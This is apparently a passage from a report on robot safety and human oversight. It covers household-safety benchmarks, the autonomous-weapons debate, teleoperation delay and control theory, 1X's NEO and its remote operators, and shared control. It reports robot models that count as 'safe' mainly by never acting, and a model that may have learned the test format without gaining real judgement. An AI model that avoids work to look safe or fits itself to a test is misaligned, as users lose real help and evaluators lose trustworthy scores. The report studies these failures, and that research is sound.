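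A high score on the 2025 questions would show that a model has useful common knowledge about danger. It would show much less about the model's ability to weigh aims against each other, because Jindal and colleagues removed the scenarios on which their raters disagreed. They needed clear answers for marking, but this excludes cases where sensible people differ, like the pill bottle left out as a reminder. The questions also reveal part of the answer, because a choice between burns and poisoning implies that there is an injury to look for, whereas a robot clearing a table has to notice the danger while doing something else. The harmless video clips only partly correct for this.

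Training can also raise a model's score more than it broadens the model's judgement. Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model on just 200 examples, made the same way as the test images, and its violation rate fell below that of every major model. This could mean that a little safety training has a large effect, or that the model learned to answer this type of question. Testing it on dangers from a different source would help show which explanation is right.

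### Acting safely

A robot can correctly identify a hazard and still knock it over. In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulated robot arm and 200 household tasks, such as fetching an object from a crowded table or putting one in a drawer. Each task had a safety rule separate from its goal. They also varied the object's colour and position, the wording of the instruction and the room, for a total of 1,000 scenarios and more than 23,000 runs.

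They wrote the rules in a formal logic, so that a program could check every step without relying on another AI model's opinion. For a jar that the robot has to close before lifting, the rule can be put as

not lifted **W** closed,

where **W** means "until, or for ever". The jar must stay down until it is closed, and if the robot never closes it, the jar must never leave the table. A robot that does nothing therefore obeys the rule. Models without special training broke no rule in 78–83% of runs, but they completed at most 1.8% of the tasks. Between half and four-fifths of their safe runs were ones in which the arm never touched a relevant object.

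To separate caution from inactivity, Peng and colleagues use the relation

overall violation rate = share of runs in which the robot touches something × violation rate in those runs.

Physical Intelligence's π0.5 acted 41% of the time and was unsafe in 54% of those cases, so its overall rate of unsafe action was about 22%. After training on demonstrations that obeyed the rules, it acted 84% of the time and was unsafe in 21% of those cases, which lowered the overall rate to about 18%. The same training raised the overall rate for its predecessor, π0, from 16.7% to 23.8%, because the arm acted far more often, even though it was safer each time it acted.

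The best of the four trained models completed 29.8% of the tasks safely and the worst 7.5%. Between 6% and 21% of the runs that reached the goal broke the rule on the way. No model exceeded 2% on putting things into drawers, or on cleaning a container with a sponge before pouring in food. Newer models such as π0.7 were not tested and may well do better. But *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that fifteen models that completed more than 90% of simulated tabletop tasks still did something unsafe, such as pressing too hard or disturbing nearby objects, in 18–28% of episodes.

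Telling the robot the rule helped only sometimes. Peng and colleagues trained versions of each model with and without the rule in plain English. With the rule, π0.5's rate of safe behaviour once it had touched something rose from 61% to 74% for the jar but fell from 70% to 62% for stacked dishes. Giving a robot a rule evidently doesn't guarantee that the robot will follow it.

In *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), another set of simulated tests, changing the scene or the camera's view reduced safety far more than ordinary rewording did. In *ManiGuard*, a new background or object colour hurt π0.5's results most, although a smaller model completed almost no tasks safely when the instruction was reworded. A jar's colour doesn't affect whether it needs a lid, so these models seem to have learned partly what safe scenes look like rather than what makes them safe.

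A good *ManiGuard* score would be stronger evidence than a good quiz score, because it would show that the robot kept the rules while moving. But it would cover only the rules somebody wrote. If no rule mentioned hobs, the arm could close the jar, lift it correctly and put it down on a lit hob, and the run would still count as safe. The simulated results also only partly predict how real robots behave. When Peng and colleagues repeated some tasks on a physical arm, the models' ranking for safe success stayed the same, but simulated and real violation rates were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.09, where 1 would be perfect).

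A high score on either kind of test also wouldn't settle where a robot may work. *ARC* notes that ASIMOV-Agentic tests a model but doesn't certify a whole robot or establish what it may do at a particular site. Google DeepMind's own model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids safety-critical uses, including healthcare and transport. The company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the feature that stops a robot when people approach as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

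### Three arguments for keeping a person in control

People who want a human in charge of a robot may have quite different reasons, and better robots would answer only some of them.

The simplest reason to keep judgement with people is that they are more competent than robots. DeepMind's figures, as reported by Utomo, give this some support. ER 2 scored 74.0% when it directed a person operating a robot remotely and 60.0% when it directed a robot's own software. The person may have filled in what the instructions left out, or may just have been better at moving the arm. Either way, this argument depends on performance, so it weakens as robots improve. It may already be weak when the person is a remote worker who has a few seconds to decide and gets no feedback.

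Another reason is that someone must be answerable. If an operation goes wrong, the patient's family can ask the surgeon to explain it, and a hospital or court can hold her to account. A robot can't lose a licence or owe anyone an apology. More reliable robots would cause fewer harms that need answering for, but somebody would still have to answer for the rest. This argument doesn't always require a person at the controls, though. A manufacturer could accept responsibility for a robot that works alone, and a supervisor who had no real chance to intervene is a poor person to blame. (Philosophers call a harm for which nobody seems fairly blameable a responsibility gap.)

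The last argument is that some decisions should not be made by a machine, however well it would make them. A widow might want to sort her husband's belongings herself, even if a robot could predict every choice, because the value lies partly in her making the decisions. When a decision concerns someone else's life, the stronger claim is that this person is owed consideration by someone who can grasp what a life is worth. One reason to believe this is Cantwell Smith's view that judgement requires caring. Better performance would not weaken the claim, which would lose its force only if machines came to care about what they were doing.

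People can use this argument to present dislike of a new machine as a principle, so its supporters need to explain which decisions it covers and why. Few people would think a robot wrongs anyone by deciding how hard to grip a glass, even though a bad decision could cut somebody.

### Lethal force

All three arguments appear in the dispute over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The laws of war require fighters to distinguish civilians from combatants, and forbid attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. "Excessive" is a very open-ended standard, and applying it means weighing lives against an advantage that isn't measured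 in lives.

The report imagines a frightened mother running towards her two children and shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier could recognise her fear and the children's game, but a robot might see a person charging and two others with weapons. The report adds that a robot has no compassion to restrain it, that soldiers sometimes refuse orders to fire on their own people, and that it would be unclear whom to hold responsible for an unlawful killing.

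The roboticist Ronald Arkin replies that this compares robots with an idealised soldier. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is certain. It also doesn't panic or seek revenge. Arkin proposes an "ethical governor", software that blocks any attack the rules don't permit. His standard allows the robot some mistakes, as long as it obeys the laws of war better than soldiers do.

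He also points to the *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's equipment showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. They had decided that they were under attack and interpreted what they saw to fit that belief. The crew failed at the kind of noticing that others cite as a reason to keep people in control.

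Arkin is right that fear makes soldiers dangerous, but this supports autonomy less than it first appears to. A remotely operated robot can also hold its fire, since its operator is in no danger, so a person can still make the decision without being on the battlefield. The survey and the *Vincennes* show how people fail, but not that a machine would do better. In *ManiGuard*, trained models broke household rules in 21–42% of the runs in which they touched anything. The comparison is loose, because moving jars is very different from choosing targets, but it is also much easier to tell whether a lid is on than whether a man is surrendering.

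Arkin doesn't want such weapons in use yet either. In 2013 he supported a moratorium until they could meet his standard, and opposed a permanent ban because it would rule out a technology that might save civilians. Evidence could therefore in principle settle his disagreement with Human Rights Watch about competence.

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended that governments prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people, partly on the ethical ground that software and sensors should not replace human decisions about life and death. That objection would apply even to a robot that met Arkin's standard. But if such a robot did kill fewer civilians, refusing to use it would lead to more deaths, and the ICRC's supporters would have to justify them. They could reply that killing someone lawfully requires a person who considers that life and is able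 to refuse. The same reply would also be an objection to having a human operator approve each target after looking at a screen for a few seconds.

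## How remote operation works and where it fails

Remote operation lets a person use her judgement in a place without being there. She knows what is happening there only through the robot's sensors, and her commands have to travel back to its motors. Engineers call this a loop because each movement changes what the sensors pick up next.

NEO, a humanoid home robot, is a useful example of the loop between operator and robot because its maker, 1X, offers remote operators as part of the product. Suppose NEO is standing at a kitchen table and an operator in an office wants it to pick up a wet glass.

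### One turn of the loop

Remote operation starts with two fisheye cameras in the robot's head. By 1X's specifications, each has 8.85 megapixels and runs at 90 frames a second. Uncompressed, at 24 bits per pixel, the two video streams would total about 38 gigabits a second, roughly 1,900 times what a home connection with a 20-megabit upload can carry. So the robot has to send fewer or smaller frames and compress them. Compression removes fine detail first, such as the rim of a wet glass and the film of water on it.

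Next the pictures cross a network. Distance usually adds less delay than encoding, crowded Wi-Fi and decoding, since a signal in optical fibre takes only about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km. When data goes missing, the system can wait for it, which delays the picture, or carry on without it, which makes the picture freeze or break up.

1X's operators watch the robot's camera feed in a Quest 3 virtual-reality headset, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. The headset's view is about 110 degrees wide, compared with nearly 200 for a person's own eyes, so the operator may miss the robot's elbow drifting towards the pill bottle or a child arriving from the left. Two cameras give the operator some sense of depth, which a flat screen wouldn't. But people also judge depth by moving their heads, and that works badly if the view updates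 late.

Remote operation impairs the sense of touch most. The operator can't tell straight away whether a surface is soft or fragile, and Road to VR compares this to pouring red wine with both hands numb.

Then she decides what to do and moves her hands. Her two controllers record where her hands are and which buttons she presses. Each of NEO's hands can move in 22 separate ways, so software has to turn a squeeze of the trigger into a posture for all the fingers. The software must also keep the robot upright, because a person at a distance can't feel it start to tip. The arm then moves, the cameras record the new scene, and the loop begins again.

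### Acting on an old picture

Communication delay increases the stopping distance of a remotely driven car. At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres a second, so if the picture takes 0.3 seconds to reach the operator, it is about 4 metres out of date when she sees it. If she needs one second to react to a child stepping into the road, and her command takes another 0.1 seconds to reach the car, the car travels 19 metres between the child stepping out and the brakes engaging. It needs about 14 more to stop on a dry road, or 33 in total. A driver in the car with the same reactions would stop in about 28.

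Delay also makes steady control harder. Say that the gripper is a distance x off target and the operator corrects the error she sees at a rate k. If her view of each correction lags by a round trip of τ seconds, the error changes as

dx/dt = −k · x(t − τ).

Without delay the error always shrinks. With delay it dies away only if

k × τ < π/2, or about 1.57.

Above that limit, the operator keeps correcting an error she has already fixed, and overshoots further each time. An operator with k = 3 per second, who would remove nearly two-thirds of an error in a third of a second if there were no delay, is below the limit at τ = 0.3 seconds (kτ = 0.9) but above it at 0.6 seconds (kτ = 1.8). Real people anticipate, so the exact limit doesn't apply to them, but they still have to correct more gently as the delay grows.

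They can also stop correcting continuously. William Ferrell, an engineer at MIT, gave people a simple remote arm with delays of up to about three seconds in *Remote Manipulation with Transmission Delay* (1965). They took to making one move, waiting for the picture to catch up, and then making the next. This *move-and-wait* strategy kept their work accurate but slow, because each pause adds at least one round trip:

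time with delay ≈ time without delay + number of pauses × τ.

A 20-second job takes 50 seconds if the operator has to pause ten times for a three-second delay. Pausing is tolerable when stacking plates but useless when driving a car in traffic, because the scene keeps changing during the pause.

Much shorter delays also do measurable harm. In *Lag as a Determinant of Human Performance in Interactive Systems*, MacKenzie and Ware (1993) had people point at targets on a screen. With a lag of 225 milliseconds between hand and cursor, people took 64% longer and made about three times as many errors, and the lag did more harm when the target was small or far away. In *Teleoperation: The Holy Grail to Solve Problems of Automated Driving?*, Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues (2019) tested 28 people in a driving simulator and found that a latency of about 300 milliseconds made their driving worse.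 Varying the delay did not consistently make it worse still, which is mildly surprising because a changing delay ought to be harder to learn. Xu and colleagues (2014) reported that medical students on a surgical simulator performed well with delays up to about 200 milliseconds and poorly above 700.

All of these delays run from when the operator moves a hand or wheel to when they see the result. They don't establish a single safe limit, because the effect of a delay depends on the task. A quarter of a second is a serious handicap when hitting a small target quickly but hardly matters when choosing which cupboard to open. Simulators also leave out fear, fatigue and months of practice, which could raise or lower the thresholds.

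### When the force arrives late

Sending forces back to the operator's hand is meant to replace the missing sense of touch, but with delay it can make the whole system shake. Ferrell described the problem in *Delayed Force Feedback* (1966). An operator can ignore a delayed picture until it catches up, but a delayed force pushes her hand, which sends the robot a new command.

Imagine that the robot has hold of a stuck drawer, which resists like a spring of stiffness K. The operator's controller has damping b, meaning a resistance that grows with speed, like stirring honey. Leave out the weight of the controller and her arm. If she relaxes her grip, the motion follows the same equation as before, with K/b in place of k, so the shaking dies away only if

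K × τ / b < π/2.

A stiffer contact or a longer delay needs more damping. For a fairly soft contact that pushes back with 10 newtons per centimetre, a round-trip delay of 0.1 seconds requires damping of at least 64 newtons for each metre per second of speed, so moving the controller at 10 cm a second takes over 6 newtons. With a delay of half a second, the same movement takes 32 newtons, about the force needed to hold up a 3 kg weight. Damping that heavy hides the gentle forces the operator wants to feel.

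*Passivity-based control* is a subtler remedy. A device is passive if it never gives out more energy than it has taken in, and passive devices stay passive when someone joins them together. Springs and drawers qualify, and a relaxed human arm roughly does. A delayed link that passes on raw forces and speeds doesn't, because the force at one end no longer matches the movement at the other, so the link can add energy from nowhere. Niemeyer and Slotine (1991), in *Stable Adaptive Teleoperation*, avoid this by sending two mixtures of force F and speed v:

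u = (bv + F) / √(2b) and w = (bv − F) / √(2b).

The power going into the link is F × v, which equals ½(u² − w²). The signal u carries energy out and w carries it back, so the energy in the link is just the energy of the signals in transit. If the delay is constant, that energy can't be negative, however long the delay is. If it varies, the controller has to track the energy and add damping when the total goes negative. A hard wall also feels softer to the operator as the delay grows.

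Other remedies give the operator something current to react to. In a *predictive display*, a drawn copy of the robot is laid over the delayed video and responds to her commands at once. Bejczy, Kim and Venema presented one in *The Phantom Robot* (1990). The display predicts the arm's movements well because the arm's geometry is known, but it can't predict the grandchild's. Du, Vann and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to touch in *Sensory Manipulation as a Countermeasure to Robot Teleoperation Delays*. They gave 41 people immediate simulated forces while the picture still lagged, and the participants finished the task faster and found the delay less troublesome. If the simulation is wrong, though, the operator may feel a full bottle when the real one is empty.

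The last remedy is a *local reflex*, which runs on the robot without a network and takes the fastest decisions away from the operator. A glass that slips free falls 44 cm in 0.3 seconds, so an operator whose picture is that old cannot save it. Al Bayan's *بأوتار صناعية.. «1X» تطور يداً روبوتية تنافس حركة الإنسان* reports 1X's claim that sensors in NEO's newest fingers can detect an object starting to slip and tighten the grip before it falls. Such a hand would have a sense of touch that its remote operator lacks. Space engineers used a similar approach in 1993, when operators on the ground controlled ROTEX, a German robot arm aboard a space shuttle, with a round-trip delay of five to seven seconds. The operators used a predicted picture, and sensors in the gripper handled the fine corrections.

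### When the link drops

A robot usually detects a broken connection with a timer that restarts at every message from the operator. If nothing arrives within a set time, such as half a second, the robot treats the link as lost. A shorter limit makes it stop at every brief interruption, while a longer one leaves it following old instructions. A vehicle moving at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres in half a second. The type of command also matters, because an arm told to go to a point will stop when it gets there, while an arm told to keep moving at 10 cm a second will continue until something stops it.

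How a robot should respond to a lost connection depends on the robot and its task. An arm above an empty table can freeze. If it is holding a glass, it has to keep its grip, so cutting the power could be the wrong response. NEO weighs 30 kg and would fall over without power, possibly onto someone. A car that stops in the fast lane creates a new danger, so it needs to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, such as being parked at the kerb. A drone has to hover, land or fly home, though jamming gives armies a reason to let it do more than that.

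While the link is down, a robot's behaviour depends entirely on its mechanics and its program. If a wrong move during that time could hurt someone, the developers must decide beforehand what the robot will do and give it enough sensing to do it. Every remotely operated robot that can cause harm therefore needs some autonomy. A slow inspection robot on a flat floor may need only a brake that closes when the signal stops. A remotely driven car has to steer, watch for traffic and find a place to stop, so it is remotely operated only while the network works.

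### Strangers in the house

A connection that lets an employee move a robot's arms could let an intruder move them too. In 2024, strangers took over Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several American homes and shouted racist abuse through the speakers. A robot with hands could also open a door or turn on a hob. Encryption and identity checks make a takeover less likely. Limits on force and speed reduce the harm from one, but only if nobody can remove them over the network. An off switch on the robot lets people in the room stop it if other protections fail.

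Ordinary leaks, by people authorised to see a robot's pictures, get less attention than hijacking. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* recounts that in 2020, test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner photographed their testers' homes to train software. Gig workers in Venezuela labelled the pictures and shared some in closed social-media groups, including one of a woman on the toilet. The testers had agreed to the data collection, and the companies involved said that the sharing broke their contracts, but neither the agreement nor the contracts prevented the leak.

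Recordings can also end up with the police or in court. Kathleen McGee, a lawyer who used to head the New York Attorney General's internet bureau, told TechRadar that data a user believes to be private may be open to a subpoena or search warrant (*Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, 2025). She also said that removing someone's data from a model that has already learned from it is "virtually impossible". TechRadar also polled its WhatsApp followers about a home robot learning from data in their homes. Of the 870 who answered, 340 called it awful and a breach of privacy, while 409 were unsure but liked the idea of a robot housekeeper. The respondents follow a technology site and chose to answer, so the figures describe technology enthusiasts better than the public.

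### NEO in late 2026

1X opened orders for NEO in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. At the launch, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich promised in *NEO Home Robot* (2025) that it would open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights from the first day. They also described it folding laundry and tidying shelves, and offered a "1X Expert" for any chore it doesn't know. According to OODA Loop's *1x neo household robot set to launch by the end of 2026*, the company hasn't specified which functions will run without human help. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that NEO probably can't do a task longer than 30 seconds on its own. SMARTmania reports that cooking is blocked at first, and the chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has ruled out handling hot, sharp or very heavy things.

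The best public demonstration of NEO's abilities was for the Wall Street Journal in 2025, and Road to VR notes that the robot did nothing by itself. SMARTmania describes an early press trial in which a person wearing a headset controlled NEO. The robot took over a minute to bring water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. Because a person was in control, these times reflect the robot's body, the headset and the connection more than the software.

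1X has since tried to reduce the need for experts. In January 2026 it introduced a model that generates a short video of the task and then converts the video into movements. The company's clips show NEO ironing a shirt, opening sliding doors and scrubbing a plate, but a selection of successes can't show how often NEO fails. According to SMARTmania, planning five seconds of movement takes twelve seconds of computing. A robot that waited for each plan would therefore be moving less than a third of the time. NEO also still has trouble pouring.

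When NEO cannot do a chore, the owner books a session and gives an expert access to the robot by voice or phone. The expert is a 1X employee in the United States. Lights on the robot's ears change colour while the expert is connected. 1X says experts guide the robot or supervise it remotely. When they steer its movements through a headset, as in the press trial, this is remote operation in the strict sense. Owners can also steer NEO from anywhere with their own headset.

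The expert sees the home from about an adult's eye level and, according to BGR, hears it as well. Owners have several ways to limit this, though each leaves something open:

| The owner can | This stops | This remains |
|---|---|---|
| Decline to book an expert | Any 1X worker from operating the robot | Chores that NEO can't do alone stay undone |
| Mark rooms as forbidden | NEO from entering them | NEO can't clean those rooms by itself either |
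| Rely on 1X to blur people | The expert from seeing them clearly | Letters on the table and dishes in the sink stay visible |
| Refuse to share data for improvement | 1X from using it to train NEO | Some sensor data still goes to 1X's servers to complete tasks, where the company promises not to store it |

These options let owners refuse remote sessions, but refusing means giving up help with the complicated chores that people would buy a humanoid for. Børnich told the Wall Street Journal that buyers in 2026 accept a "social contract", because "If we don’t have your data, we can’t make the product better." That is hard to reconcile with the promise that anyone can opt out, and visitors and children never agreed to the contract.

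So far, most of the safeguards are company statements. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) require customers to consent to its *Privacy Policy* (2025), which covers the website, orders and job applications but doesn't mention the robot's cameras. Under the same terms, product descriptions are general illustrations and carry no warranty. Customers get a separate contract when 1X invites them to complete the purchase, and that would be the natural place to make these safeguards binding.

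1X (2026) says it sold its first year's capacity of over 10,000 NEO robots within five days, but customers had paid only a refundable $200 deposit for a place on a waiting list with no guaranteed date. Production began in California in April 2026, and the first robots went to the company's laboratory and to employees' homes. On 25 October, Computerra's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) announced in its headline that humanoids had finally arrived in people's flats, but its summary says only that NEO is on sale and works under an operator's control. Nine days later, Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called the robot "upcoming" and noted that 1X had promised deliveries to homes before the end of the year. Customers were therefore probably still waiting in early November, and the claim that NEO will do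 most household work alone had not yet been tested in an ordinary home.

Børnich expects the need for operators to shrink as recordings of their interventions improve the software. But he thinks remote operation will "never disappear", Xataka's *Bern Bornich, CEO de 1X* reports. He uses NEO to attend company meetings while travelling.

### Operators the audience doesn't see

1X tells customers about its operators, but other companies have been less forthcoming. According to SMARTmania, Tesla's Optimus robots poured drinks and chatted with guests at an October 2024 event while people remotely controlled part of their work, and Elon Musk didn't mention this on stage. At least the robots' balance must have been automatic.

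Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain* describes robot demonstrations that looked autonomous because the operators were hidden behind the stage. The operators' work took intensive training, but nobody gave them credit for it. Helpers can go unacknowledged even when the audience can see them. At a robot race, two engineers held a frame to catch a humanoid if it fell, and two more steered it by keyboard and remote control. When it crossed the finish line, the project lead presented it as the team's latest robot.

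Hiding a robot's remote operator misleads people about what they most need to know before buying. Someone who believes that software poured the drink will expect the robot to work unsupervised in her kitchen, and she won't think to ask who else might be looking through its cameras. The Wall Street Journal's viewers could at least see that they were being offered a slow robot with a human operator.

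## Sharing control and asking for help

An operator who controls every movement of a robot has to work from delayed video and with little sense of touch. Software can relieve her by sharing control with her, which only helps if it correctly predicts what she is trying to do. It can also do the work alone and call her when it runs into trouble, but this only works if it can detect when it is likely to make a mistake.

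### The blending rule

Shared control often uses a weighted sum of the person's command, u_human, and the software's, u_robot:

u = (1 − α) · u_human + α · u_robot.

Here u is the command that reaches the arm, and α is again the software's share of control, from 0 to 1. The software's command is the one it would give by itself to reach the goal it has inferred.

Assistance of this kind is old. In 1963 Raymond Goertz proposed manipulators for radioactive material that could turn a crank even when the operator's movements were imprecise. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, showed that many later methods are versions of the blending rule that differ mainly in how they set α. They proposed that α should rise with the software's confidence in its guess. One simple measure of confidence is

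c = max(0, 1 − d/D),

where d is the gripper's distance from the object that the software takes to be the goal, and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero.

Suppose that D is 40 cm, that α equals c, and that the software always guesses the nearest object. An operator reaches past the pill bottle towards the glass, which stands further to the right. When the gripper is 10 cm to the right of the bottle, c is 0.75. She pushes right at 8 cm a second, while the software pushes left at the same speed, so the arm moves at

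0.25 × 8 − 0.75 × 8 = −4 cm a second.

The arm goes back towards the bottle even though she is pushing the other way. If the designer had capped α at 0.4, the arm would have moved towards the glass at 1.6 cm a second. At exactly 0.5 it would have stalled. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that a person can escape such a stall by pushing differently, unless the software exactly cancels every possible input or has taken full control and is holding the arm still.

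They tested a "timid" setting, in which α rises with the software's confidence but never reaches 1, against an "aggressive" one, in which the software takes over once its confidence passes a threshold. Eight students controlled a robot arm by moving their own. Each grasped an object under both settings, in easy or hard tasks, with the software's guesses either right or wrong. Wrong guesses added about 30 seconds, roughly the length of an average trial (28 seconds). On hard tasks with a correct guess, the aggressive setting was faster for every student. From this one small experiment, they estimated that the aggressive setting saves time overall only if the software is wrong in fewer than 16% of cases.

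Some students followed the aggressive robot's motion without realising that they weren't in control. This is pleasant when the software correctly guesses what the user wants, but it means people can feel in charge of a decision the software has made. Dragan and Srinivasa concluded in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013) that α, the software's share of control, should depend on the software's confidence in itself and in the user, and also on who the user is.

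### Guessing the goal

Guessing the nearest object ignores where the hand came from. A better method asks how well each possible goal explains the person's movements so far, using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | movements) = P(movements | goal) × P(goal) / P(movements).

P(goal) is the probability of a goal before she moves, and P(movements) is the sum of the top line over all possible goals, which makes the results total 1. If the glass and the bottle start at 50% each, and her first push is four times as likely if she wants the glass as if she wants the bottle, the probability that she wants the glass rises to 80%. A second push with the same ratio raises it to 94%. To estimate how likely a movement is, the software usually assumes that people become exponentially less likely to take a route as it becomes less efficient.

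Operators don't always move straight toward the object they want. Dragan and Srinivasa saw some students move one joint at a time, which can look like reaching for the wrong object. When two objects are in line with the hand, it is also hard to tell which one the operator wants until the hand has passed the nearer one.

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) describes a way to help before the person's goal is clear. For each movement, the software estimates the remaining effort to reach every possible goal, weights each estimate by that goal's probability, and picks the movement with the lowest total. If the glass and the bottle are both ahead, moving forward helps with either. The software uses only the person's inputs as evidence of the goal. If it also counted the arm's own motion towards the bottle, it would assign the bottle a higher probability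 simply because it had acted on its first guess.

Ten people with experience in robotics used joysticks to make a robot arm pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, both with blending and with the new method, in which the software helps towards all the goals at once. They finished faster and with less input using the new method, but they slightly preferred blending. Their average rating was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (the new method), though the preference wasn't statistically significant. One participant complained that the faster system seemed to have a mind of its own. Speed alone is therefore a poor measure of shared control, at least for people who care how the arm reaches the object.

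Later systems are designed to show users the software's guess about what they want to do. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a method for people with motor impairments who control a robot arm. When two objects lie in similar directions, the shortest path doesn't show which one the software has picked, so the arm takes a path that makes the choice clear. The method also gives the person more control when the software's confidence in its guess is low. In simulation and with a real arm, users understood the software's guesses better and needed less effort than with standard assistance.

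*Assistron* (2026) combines joystick and voice commands with a vision-language-action model. Its users had to put objects back into an arrangement that the robot didn't know. They gave active input 56.5% of the time, and the robot worked by itself for the rest. That much input wouldn't leave a user free to run a second robot at the same time.

### Drilling and bolting

The most detailed recent comparison comes from construction. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics*, built a two-armed robot to install brackets on façades and tested it on a concrete plate in a laboratory. Ten novices operated it through a virtual-reality headset, with either full or partial control. In the partial-control (semi-autonomous) mode, they chose the target and brought the tool near it, while the robot aligned and drove the tool. The weights for blending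 human and robot control were fixed in advance for each stage and didn't depend on confidence. In a third mode, the robot followed a fixed program without help.

Each figure in the table comes from 100 trials.

| Task | Remote operation | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling a hole | 53% | 82% | 96% |
| Placing a bracket | 4% | 81% | 97% |
| Fastening a screw with two arms | 3% | 68% | 93% |

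The novices also found semi-autonomous drilling much less tiring. Their average score on a workload questionnaire fell from 61.7 to 32.9 out of 100.

Remote operation did badly partly because the test made it difficult. Chen and colleagues placed the parts so that the operator had to swing the arm round to the other side of the plate, which the robot did automatically in the other modes. The operators were novices who had 20 minutes to get used to the headset and three practice attempts per task, and experts would surely have done better. Delay is unlikely to explain the result, since commands took only 45 milliseconds to reach the robot.

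The autonomous program lost its lead when conditions got worse. With a quarter of the drilling target hidden, it still had a higher success rate than the semi-autonomous mode (91% to 81%). It fell behind with half the target hidden (56% to 77%) and further behind with three-quarters hidden (33% to 73%). Moving objects in the workspace cut its success rate to 42%, against 74% with a person involved. The people could reinterpret the scene, but they could also retry a failed step, so some of their advantage may come from having a second chance. The program could neither retry nor replan, and a more capable autonomous robot might have kept more of its lead.

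Which steps the person does seems to matter more than how many. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues shifted the five steps of drilling from the robot to the person one at a time. The success rate was 96% when the robot did every step, 92% when the person chose the target, and 88% when they also brought the drill close. It fell to 72% when they also did the fine alignment, and the average tilt of the hole rose from 3 to 12 degrees. When the person did all five steps, it was 53%. These novices contributed best by deciding where the hole should go and leaving the precise movement to the robot.

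*Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that tightens bolts on pipe clamps of a type planned for a nuclear research facility. The system divides the job into steps, each controlled by either the robot or the operator, rather than mixing their commands. The robot approaches the bolt, locates it, fits the driver over it, tightens it, loosens its hold and backs away. After each step, the operator must approve the result before the robot continues. She can also have the step repeated or take over with a hand controller that relays forces.

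Pagliara and colleagues simulated two faults. In one, they gave the robot a bolt position that was about 4 cm off, and the operator stopped the arm and fitted the driver by hand. In the other, the motor that turns the bolt had failed, so the operator had to tighten it by moving the whole arm. This worked in 19 of 20 trials. In the failed trial, the arm hit itself and the operator didn't notice, although the screen showed the robot's posture. Each takeover took between 3 and 10 seconds.

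A single experienced operator did all the manual trials, and the researchers supplied the bolt's position instead of testing a vision system. The 95% success rate therefore shows that a skilled person can take over and finish this job, but not how often the robot would need help or whether an ordinary operator would notice the fault. More training also wouldn't stop operators from approving some leaking joints, because a joint can leak even when the torque and camera picture they see are both acceptable.

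A handover of 3 to 10 seconds is fast enough for a bolt, which stays where it is, but far too slow for a glass that has started to slip.

### When a robot should ask

A robot that works by itself needs a rule for when to call someone. Asking makes sense if it lowers the expected cost:

robot's error rate × harm > person's error rate × harm + cost of asking.

The robot should ask a person for help when the expected harm from acting alone is greater than the expected harm if the person decides, plus the cost of her time and of the delay. Harm and cost need to be measured in the same unit, such as pounds.

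Suppose a mistake does 1,000 units of harm, the person is wrong 0.5% of the time, and asking itself does 5 units of harm. The expected harm from asking is then 1,000 × 0.005 + 5 = 10. A robot that is wrong 2% of the time should ask, because the expected harm from acting alone is 20. A robot that is wrong only 0.8% of the time should act alone even though the person is more accurate, because the expected harm is 8.

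Equivalently, the robot should ask if its error rate exceeds the person's by more than the cost of asking divided by the harm. In the example, this margin is half a percentage point. For a dropped spoon, with a harm of 10, the margin is 50 points, so the robot should hardly ever ask. For a medicine mistake, with a harm of 100,000, it is 0.005 points, so the robot should ask whenever the person is even slightly better.

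Both error rates should be for the cases the robot would actually refer, because averages over all the work can give the wrong answer. Suppose the robot that errs 0.8% of the time has an error rate of 0.1% on the nine jobs in ten that are easy and 7.1% on the one that is hard. Acting alone on a hard job then costs 71, rather than the 8 calculated from the average. The person's average of 0.5% is also misleading, because hard jobs are hard for her too. If she gets 3% of them wrong, asking costs 35 and is clearly worthwhile. If she gets 7% wrong, asking costs 75, and the robot might as well act alone.

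A human helper's error rate includes lapses of attention, and remote assistants have given driverless cars wrong answers on the road. If neither the robot's judgement nor the helper's is good enough, the robot may be able to leave the job undone. For example, leaving a pill bottle on the table for an hour may do less expected harm than acting on either one's guess.

### How a robot estimates its own uncertainty

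To apply the rule, the robot has to estimate an error rate for the present case. One approach is to generate several possible movements and measure how much they differ. But the movements can differ even when they would all work. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) points out, for example, that there are many good ways to grasp a cup. Another approach is to use the probabilities that a network assigns to its own answers, but these are often too high.

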